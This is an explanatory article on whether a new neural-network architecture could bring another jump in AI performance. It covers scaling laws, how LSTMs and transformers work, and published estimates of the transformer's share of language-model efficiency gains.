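# Will a new neural-network architecture drive the next rise in AI performance?

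## What is an architecture, and what would a new performance curve be?

A neural network's architecture is the fixed pattern of operations that turns an input into an output. Most leading language models share one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. It displaced an older family, the recurrent networks, and language models then improved much faster with added computing power. Researchers disagree about whether another architecture could bring a second change of that kind, partly because of the evidence and partly because "better" can mean different things. A new design may save a fixed share of computing power, save a share that grows with the size of the training run, or open up a different way to improve performance.

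### Networks, tokens and loss

A neural network consists of simple processing units, loosely inspired by nerve cells and arranged in successive layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Training compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network, in which early layers might come to detect edges and deeper layers faces.

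A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured performance by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so a lower loss is better. The loss for a single token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The paper used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.76 nats means that the model gives the right token a probability of about one in sixteen, taking the geometric average.

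Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it with a rule of thumb that the field still uses. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes about twice as many. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. The largest run in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) had about 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or roughly 10^20 FLOP. The rule leaves out the part of a transformer's compute that grows with the length of the text it processes. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect that part at 1,024 tokens, but it matters for architectures whose main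 selling point is processing long texts with less compute.

### What counts as architecture

An LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer alternates attention layers, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It has no running memory. These are differences in architecture, which is distinct from size, data, training method, and hardware. Engineers can build either kind of network with a million parameters or with billions. The data is the text the model learns from. The training method includes the rule for adjusting the weights and any later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The hardware is the chips that do the arithmetic, and apart from rounding, a trained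 network gives the same output on any of them.

The line between architecture and size is not perfectly sharp. A deep, narrow transformer and a shallow, wide one differ in layout, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes at equal parameter count. Treating shape as part of size therefore does little harm.

In practice these ingredients change together, so separating their effects takes a deliberate experiment. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained the combinations from scratch. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 3.7 doesn't measure architecture alone, because a recipe bundles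 architectural changes with optimizers, starting weights and learning-rate schedules. The recipes at both ends of the range, GPT-2 and OLMo-2, are transformers.

### The scaling law

A performance curve shows how performance rises with some resource. For language models the best-studied one relates loss to training compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is never fully predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the loss of an ideal model of the data, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1.9 nats for the web text used there and cites other fits between about 1.7 and 2.0. The rest, A·C^(−α),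 is the reducible loss. A sets its height, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Plotted on logarithmic axes, L − E against C is a straight line with slope −α.

The exponents are small. With α = 0.08, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 17 percent, and halving that loss takes about 5,800 times the compute. With α = 0.10, halving it takes 1,024 times the compute, so a difference of 0.02 in the exponent changes the compute needed by a factor of more than five.

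For any compute budget, a developer can train a big model on few tokens or a small model on many, and the curve L(C) gives the lowest loss that any such split can achieve. Developers can use the curve to predict the loss of larger runs. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* fitted a curve to runs of spiking models, which pass signals as discrete pulses, at four small budgets and extended it to a run ten times larger than any of them. The predicted loss was 2.74 nats, and the actual loss was 2.76.

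### Shift, slope and new axis

One way to compare two methods on such a graph is to measure how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain and treats it as a single number for each improvement. Gundlach and colleagues turned it into a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

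Suppose first that a new method lowers A and leaves α unchanged. The line then shifts sideways without changing slope, and the gain is the same at every scale. Because the line is so flat, a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. With α = 0.08, a reducible loss 5 percent lower at every scale is equivalent to a gain of about 1.9. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the real compute budget multiplied by the gain "effective compute".

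If α rises instead, the slope steepens and the lines diverge, so the gain depends on the scale at which one measures it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also distinguishes shifts from changes of slope, but for a combined capability score rather than loss. Its main estimate of progress assumes that the line only shifts, and it leaves a proper test for changes of slope to future work.

A new axis adds another resource that improves performance, such as thinking time, without moving the old line. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a move from scaling up the compute that trains a model to scaling up the compute that runs it. Reasoning models use this additional compute to write out long working before they answer. None of this requires a new architecture. Researchers can still express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, but that figure leaves out the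 higher cost of running the model. In one case that Davidson and colleagues review, a system generated 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. The compute-equivalent gain was more than 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an old method has exponent 0.08 and a new one has exponent 0.10. These numbers are invented, but published fits for transformers are of the same order. Suppose also that both methods have the same irreducible loss E, which is reasonable because E depends on the text and not on the model, and that their losses are equal at some compute C0.

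When the old method's compute goes from C0 to C, its reducible loss is multiplied by (C/C0)^(−0.08). When the new method's compute goes from C0 to C′, its reducible loss is multiplied by (C′/C0)^(−0.10). Setting the two factors equal gives C′/C0 = (C/C0)^0.8, so the gain, C/C′, is (C/C0)^0.2.

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × C0 | 0.025 × C0 | 0.4 |
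| C0 | C0 | 1 |
| 10 × C0 | 6.3 × C0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 × C0 | 250 × C0 | 4 |
| 100,000 × C0 | 10,000 × C0 | 10 |
| 10,000,000,000 × C0 | 100,000,000 × C0 | 100 |

Here, C is the old method's compute. Davidson and colleagues use the new method's compute instead, which gives an exponent of 0.25 for the same two lines, so gains quoted under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

A laboratory that tests the new method at C0 finds a tie and has no reason to continue. At a hundredth of C0, the new method needs two and a half times as much compute as the old one, so it looks like a failure. Even at ten times C0, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6, and careful tuning of the old method can erase an advantage that small. Gundlach and colleagues mention a training rule called SGD, which researchers long considered inherently inferior for transformers until later work nearly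 closed the gap by using the right settings. They also say that some algorithms might do worse in small tests but better in large ones.

The remedy is to test at several scales and compare slopes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that one test is enough to find a gain known to be constant, but finding a gain that varies with scale takes many. Even then, extrapolating from a fitted slope is unreliable. If the new exponent in the example were really 0.09, the gain at ten billion times C0 would be about 13 instead of 100. Small experiments can therefore miss a real change of slope, or greatly overestimate the gain because of an error in the exponent's second decimal place.

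### Can an architecture change the slope?

Theorists and experimenters disagree on this point, at least for now. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) plotted error against the amount of training data, not compute, and found that better architectures lowered the line in each field they studied "but not the exponent".

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers reasons why the slope might not change. It splits the reducible loss into three parts. The first falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, which the paper attributes to softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The second falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because the model represents more features than its internal space has dimensions. The third falls in inverse proportion to depth, because transformer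 layers mostly average out one another's errors. Together these give a compute exponent of 1/6 whatever the details of data or design, so changing either alters only the coefficients, which is a shift in the terms used above.

Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they expect that classes of network with better exponents may exist. One candidate is a network whose layers build on each other smoothly instead of averaging. In their analysis, its depth term would fall with the cube of depth, and carrying that through the same algebra raises the compute exponent from 1/6 to 3/16. Gundlach and colleagues measured a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. The two positions are compatible if today's transformers all share one slope and LSTMs had another. In that case, minor redesigns of the transformer would be unlikely to produce a steeper curve.

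### Where hardware comes in

A faster chip does not change the relation between loss and compute. It makes operations cheaper, so a developer can move further along the same line for the same money. "New physics" here means hardware that computes with something other than conventional digital transistors, such as light or analogue currents. If such hardware only made the usual operations cheaper, it would shift the line on a graph of loss against money without changing its slope. It could matter more if it efficiently performed an operation that present chips handle badly, because designers could then use architectures that are now impractical.

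Chips and architectures can also make each other more useful. In the invented example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new method's advantage by 1.6, so cheaper chips make the better architecture more valuable and easier to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would hinder both the use and the discovery of such methods. An architecture can also be designed to make better use of the chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, gives the example of long texts, where the memory demands of the original transformer would leave a chip's arithmetic units almost idle. A 2019 variant of attention cut those demands but reduced quality somewhat, and later variants recovered most of the loss. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was of this kind, making it possible to use larger amounts of compute.

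The kind of progress researchers make may depend on how much hardware they expect to have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up, and that a lasting limit on compute could turn their attention to methods that get more out of small training runs.

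## Why did transformers replace recurrent networks?

Recurrent networks led machine translation and language modelling until 2017, but they made poor use of words far back in a text. They also had to process each text in order during training, which left much of a graphics processor idle. The transformer made better use of distant words and kept more of the processor busy.

### How an LSTM works

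A plain recurrent network keeps a hidden state h, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of the text so far. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes the update at token t as

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_e e_t + b)

Here e_t is the list of numbers representing the new token, W_h and W_e are matrices of weights, b is a list of learned constants, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The network uses the same weights at every step.

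Suppose a recurrent network makes a mistake at token 50 that it could have avoided by remembering token 10. To learn from the mistake, training has to calculate how the earlier state affected the later one. By the chain rule, that effect is a product with one factor for each of the 40 steps in between. If each factor is about 0.5, the product is about one in a trillion, which is too small for training to use (the vanishing gradient problem). If each factor is 1.5, the product is about 11 million and training becomes unstable (the exploding gradient problem). Hanada puts the typical memory of a plain recurrent network at about ten steps.

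An LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from h_{t−1} and e_t with weights of its own. At every token the layer then does four things:

1. It multiplies each number in the old cell state by the matching number in the forget gate f_t. A gate value near 0 erases the stored number, and a value near 1 keeps it.
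2. It computes a list of candidate values c̃_t from h_{t−1} and e_t, and multiplies them by the input gate i_t, which sets how much of each candidate to store.
3. It adds the two results to get the new cell state: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, where ⊙ means multiplication number by number.
4. It squeezes the cell state into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies it by the output gate o_t, which gives the new hidden state: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

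The addition in the third step helps with vanishing gradients. The direct effect of the old cell state on the new one is f_t, so with a forget gate of 0.99, about two thirds of the signal survives 40 steps. Because the gates act on each number in the cell state separately, the network can keep one number unchanged, such as one marking the subject of the sentence as plural, while it overwrites others.

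Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997, mainly to overcome vanishing gradients, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). In their version, the cell state passed from step to step with a fixed weight of one. Gers and colleagues later added the forget gate.

The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) says that LSTMs can learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. On ordinary text, the useful range was much shorter. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested trained LSTM language models by feeding them only the most recent tokens. Text more than 150 tokens back on one dataset, or 250 on another, improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only about 1 percent. This is likely because an LSTM has to fit everything that might matter later into a cell state with a fixed number of components.

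### Attention as an addition to recurrence

The limits of the fixed-size memory were clearest in translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), one LSTM encoded the source sentence as a vector that was the same size however long the sentence was, and a second LSTM generated the translation from that vector.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2014) suspected that this vector was the bottleneck. They kept the recurrent networks but stored a separate state for every source word. Before each word of the translation is written, a small network scores every stored state against the current state of the network writing the translation. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the writing network receives the weighted average of the stored states. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the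 rest of the system, so nobody has to label which words correspond. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it wrote "zone" first, with the weight on "Area", and then moved back through "Economic" and "European".

The usual measure of such systems is BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a human one from 0 to 100. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English–French score from 17.82 to 26.75. The score of the system without attention dropped sharply on long sentences, while the attention system showed no decline even at 50 words or more. After longer training, the attention system reached 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, an older phrase-based system. It beat Moses only on sentences without unknown words, by 36.15 to 35.63.

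Attention was therefore an established part of recurrent translators when *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) described Google's own, known as GNMT. GNMT stacked several LSTM layers and used attention between the source sentence and the translation. Within each sentence, information still travelled through the recurrent connections.

### The 2017 design

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and let attention carry information between the tokens of a single text as well. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value it receives. For a whole text at once, the formula is

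Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a square table with the score of every query against every key. The number d is the length of each query and key. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by its row's total. Multiplying by V then gives each token its weighted average of the values.

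Take the three tokens "Anna lost her", with d = 4 and invented numbers:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| her | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (5, 5) |

For "her", the products of its query with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 0 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). Most of the output comes from "Anna", the word that "her" refers to.

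A language model must predict each token from the earlier ones alone, so a mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The output for "Anna" therefore depends only on "Anna" itself and is (10, 0). "Lost" has scores of 0 and 1 after the division, so its weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and its output is (2.7, 7.3). No row of this calculation depends on the result of another row.

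Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from putting almost all the weight on one token, which would make the gradients extremely small. If the d entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so a typical score is about √d. The 2017 model used d = 64, which makes a typical score about 8. Without the division, a score of 8 would get about 3,000 times the weight of a score of 0.

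Each attention layer in the full model runs eight such operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. With a single full-width head, the model scored 0.9 BLEU lower than with the best setting. The feed-forward network that follows expands each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Hanada explains that attention alone is almost linear, so stacking attention layers without these networks would gain little.

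### A thousand steps or one pass

An LSTM computes its gates at token 500 from the hidden state at token 499, which depends on the gates at token 499. A recurrent layer therefore needs 1,000 steps in sequence to read 1,000 tokens, and the backward pass needs another 1,000 in reverse. A transformer layer processes all 1,000 tokens in one parallel pass. The layers still run one after another, but the 2017 model had only six in the part that read the source sentence and six in the part that wrote the translation.

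Attention suits graphics processors, which have thousands of arithmetic units and work fastest when all of them carry out the same operation on large blocks of numbers. It computes QKᵀ as a single large matrix multiplication, while a recurrent network needs a long series of small ones, each of which depends on the previous result. Engineers can keep more of the chip busy by training a recurrent network on many texts at once, but, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, memory limits how many long texts fit. Designs that match the chips of their day have an advantage largely unrelated to their other merits, an effect often called the hardware lottery.

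A transformer can do more arithmetic than a recurrent network on long texts. For n tokens with vectors of length d, the arithmetic grows with n²d in an attention layer and with nd² in a recurrent one. With d = 512, the attention layer does about a tenth as much arithmetic as the recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about twice as much for a text of 1,000 tokens. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show that on long texts the gain in speed comes from doing the work in parallel.

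During training, the whole text is already known, so a transformer can predict the next token at every position in parallel. When it writes new text, it still produces one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues named less sequential generation as a goal for later research.

Convolutional networks were another alternative to the transformer. A month before the transformer paper, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, 2017) presented ConvS2S, a translator that processed all positions in parallel. It used convolutions, which combine each token with its near neighbours, so distant words could interact only through several layers. The number of operations needed to connect two words grew in proportion to the distance between them, whereas in self-attention it is constant. Vaswani and colleagues argue that shorter paths make long-range relations easier to learn.

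### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues compared their model with the best published systems on the standard 2014 test sets. The smaller "base" transformer trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors, and the "big" one trained for 3.5 days. Each ensemble in the table below combines several separately trained models. The mixture-of-experts system was a recurrent network with many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which processed each token.

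| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
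| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The most striking result is the base model's in German, where it beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a seventh of the training compute of a single GNMT model. In French, the big model beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of its training compute, although the paper's running text gives the big model's score as 41.0, not 41.8, which would put it slightly below that ensemble. In German, the big model used as much training compute as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. The base model's French score was below those of all the earlier systems.

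The training-compute figures also need some care, because Vaswani and colleagues estimated them from training time instead of counting the operations each network required. They multiplied training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed, so time that chips spent waiting counts the same as time they spent computing. This is a fair measure for anyone who pays for chips by the hour, but it differs from the 6ND used in the scaling laws, and it mixes the efficiency of the design with how well the design suits the hardware.

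The paper also included a test outside translation, on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A four-layer transformer trained on only about 40,000 sentences scored 91.3, while an earlier recurrent sequence-to-sequence network had scored 88.3 with the same training data. Some specialised parsers scored higher than the transformer.

### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

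Translation is done one sentence at a time, so its results give little evidence about long documents. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and plotted their loss against the number of parameters. They also measured the loss separately at different positions in the context.

Near the beginning of the context, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers. The LSTMs' loss stopped falling after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling throughout the context, roughly as a power law in the token's position. The gap therefore came from later tokens, where the models had more earlier text to use. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* found that LSTMs used about 200 tokens of context, somewhat more than this plateau suggests, but its models, data and methods were different. In both studies, LSTMs gained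 little from text a few hundred tokens back.

The comparison is by parameter count, so training speed does not affect it. The transformer's better use of distant text was therefore a separate advantage from parallel training. For the same reason, the comparison does not show how much compute the change saved. Gundlach and colleagues found that this saving depends on scale and on small differences in the fitted slopes.

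Sequential training is less of a fixed limit than it seemed in 2017. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treat the hidden states for a whole text as unknowns in one large system of equations. They start with a guess and correct all the states together using Newton's method, which repeatedly solves straight-line approximations of the equations. Each correction takes about ten parallel rounds for 1,024 tokens, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Three corrections were enough in every case they tried. The method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step calculation, and they used it to train 7-billion-parameter recurrent models that reached perplexity comparable to that of similarly sized transformers.

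These were LSTMs and a related type of gated network, both modified by Danieli and colleagues so that the equations would take little computation to solve. The result suggests that recurrent networks fell behind partly because nobody had a practical way to train them in parallel at scale, though it does not show that the original 1997 LSTM would have done as well as the modified version.

### Was the transformer simpler?

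Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer as "a new simple network architecture". They removed the recurrence, cell state and gates, and did not replace them with convolutions. This made the network easier to run in parallel and easier to analyse, since any token can affect any other within a single layer.

Counting components gives a less clear answer. An LSTM layer has eight weight matrices, two for each gate and two for the candidate values. A transformer layer that reads the source sentence has six, with four for attention (counting all heads together) and two for the feed-forward network. The 2017 design also used several heads, a scaling factor, normalisation, a mask and shortcuts past each sub-layer. Training needed a special schedule that increased the size of the weight adjustments for the first 4,000 steps and then reduced it.

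Recurrent networks process words in order, but the transformer needed another way to represent word order. Attention without a mask gives each word the same output however the words are arranged, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" on its own. Vaswani and colleagues added a position encoding to each token's vector, made of sine and cosine waves with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 × 2π. They hoped that this encoding would also work on texts longer than those in training. Learned position vectors worked almost equally well, scoring 25.7 BLEU against 25.8 for the sine and cosine encoding. Many later models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the attention score reflects how far apart two tokens are.

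Another drawback was the computation needed to compare every token with every other. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million query–key pairs, and a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many. Vaswani and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens, which would lengthen the paths between distant ones.

Most of the transformer's parts came from earlier work. Bahdanau and colleagues had developed attention over stored states, and others had used attention within a single text, in a few cases without any recurrence. Dot-product attention also existed, though without the division by √d. The shortcut connections came from image recognition, and the division into a reading half and a writing half came from recurrent translation models. ConvS2S and other convolutional models were already designed to process all positions in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues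 say they were the first to build a model that turned one sequence into another with self-attention alone.

The transformer has some continuity with the LSTM. Hanada compares a forget gate close to 1 with the shortcuts in deep image networks, because both let a signal pass through many steps without fading. GNMT had running sums of this kind in two directions, from token to token in the cell state and from layer to layer in the shortcuts. The transformer kept the sum from layer to layer and replaced the sum from token to token with attention.

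## How much of AI's efficiency gain came from the transformer?

Estimates of the transformer's share of the efficiency gain in language-model training range from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. The low estimate comes from a statistical fit in which the transformer has the same advantage at every scale. The high estimate comes from small experiments in which the advantage grew with compute, extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Because efficiency gains multiply, both shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where a 10-fold gain counts as half of a 100-fold gain.

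### A fit to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that includes calendar time:

L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, L is the loss on a standard test text, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. The formula treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more data than it did. Fitting it gives the growth rates a and b that best match the observed losses. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, which they could not estimate precisely from their data. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit.

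In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extended this trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a gain of about 22,000-fold, while compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. They call the extrapolation naive, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The extrapolation starts in 2014, the first year for which they know any model's training compute, though later papers often date the gain from 2012, when the data begin.

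To estimate the transformer's effect, the researchers added a constant that multiplies the loss of the 103 transformers in the data but not of the 127 other models. The best fit put the transformers' loss 4.6 percent lower. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases in the fitted model, an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to make up that difference, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 7 is about 20 percent of the total 22,000-fold efficiency gain, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

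### Small changes, one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained new models instead of analysing old ones. They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component at a time to measure how much worse the model performs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
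|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the rule for adjusting weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sine-and-cosine position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU in the feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the effects of separate changes overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues put four early components back into the transformer together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the separate losses predicted a factor of 3.55. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the measured gain was a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. Replacing a single part does extra harm because the parts of each design suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern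 car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also found modest gains from changes of this kind. In small GPT-style models, the best combination tested increased efficiency by a factor of 3.5.

At the scale of these experiments, most of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain is unaccounted for. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the 7.9-fold gain they measured by rough figures from other papers: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisation. The result is about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

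### A steeper line than the LSTM's

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers with early components. The models ranged from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They subtracted the irreducible loss and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute.

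The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The small changes made since 2017 therefore reduced the compute needed by nearly the same factor at every scale, while the saving from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew substantially with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.1 for the early design and 2.4 for the modern one.

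An earlier study of speech also found a steeper line for the transformer. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol measured exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with the same irreducible loss for both, though the LSTMs did better at small sizes. These exponents are proportionally much closer together than those in the later study, and a tenfold increase in compute would multiply the transformer's advantage by only about 1.5.

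### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

A second gain that grew with scale came from balancing model size and training data better, not from a change in architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. GPT-3, trained before the correction, had about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error in the 2020 rule to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

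The mistake matters more as models grow. In the fitted Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss caused by limited data falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the amount of training data. If D grows only as C^0.27, where C is training compute, that part falls as C^(−0.076) and eventually makes up most of the reducible loss. With balanced growth, the whole reducible loss falls about twice as fast, as roughly C^(−0.154). Correcting the mistake improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP and about 7 for one of 10^23, according to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from this.

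Ho and colleagues calculated the gain differently and got 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. Both calculations assume that developers had been following the old rule, but Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models only the developers know which recipe they used.

### Adding up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues put the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and extended their lines to that scale. There, switching from LSTMs to early transformers under the old data rule gives a 352-fold efficiency gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7, and the gains that do not depend on scale, mostly from mixture of experts, multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,390, which matches their published 3,360 apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of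 the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16 percent and the rest for 12 percent.

These numbers come from the latest version of the paper. Revisions changed the total a great deal but the shares very little. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to the ICML 2026 conference has a total of 6,930. The first version had an even higher figure, more than 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, which an Epoch AI article repeats. In its summary of the first version, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, attributed 91 percent of the gain at 2025 compute to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together, compared with 88 percent at 2023 compute in the latest version.

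The latest total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the slopes.

### A fifth or nearly three quarters

Estimates of the transformer's own gain differ widely, and part of the difference is a matter of scale.

| Source | Basis | Transformer's compute | Gain |
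|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to published models | 10^22 FLOP | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Same fit | 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation results from 2017 | about 10^19 FLOP | 20–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fitted lines, extended | typical for 2017 | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fitted lines, extended further | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352 |

The range of 20 to 50 is probably too high for a comparison of single models. Sanderson and colleagues get both figures by comparing a single transformer with an ensemble, which takes several times as much compute to train as any of its members. Against a single GNMT system, the German results give a factor of only about 7. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with an estimate of 60, but that number comes from an earlier comparison on English–French translation, whose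 result Ho and colleagues quote as 61.

The main disagreement is about what happened after 2017. Ho and colleagues give the transformer a constant percentage advantage in loss, so its scaling line has the same slope as the LSTM's. If the advantage actually grew with the size of the training run, their formula can only count that growth as progress over time, which makes it look as if new algorithms arrived steadily.

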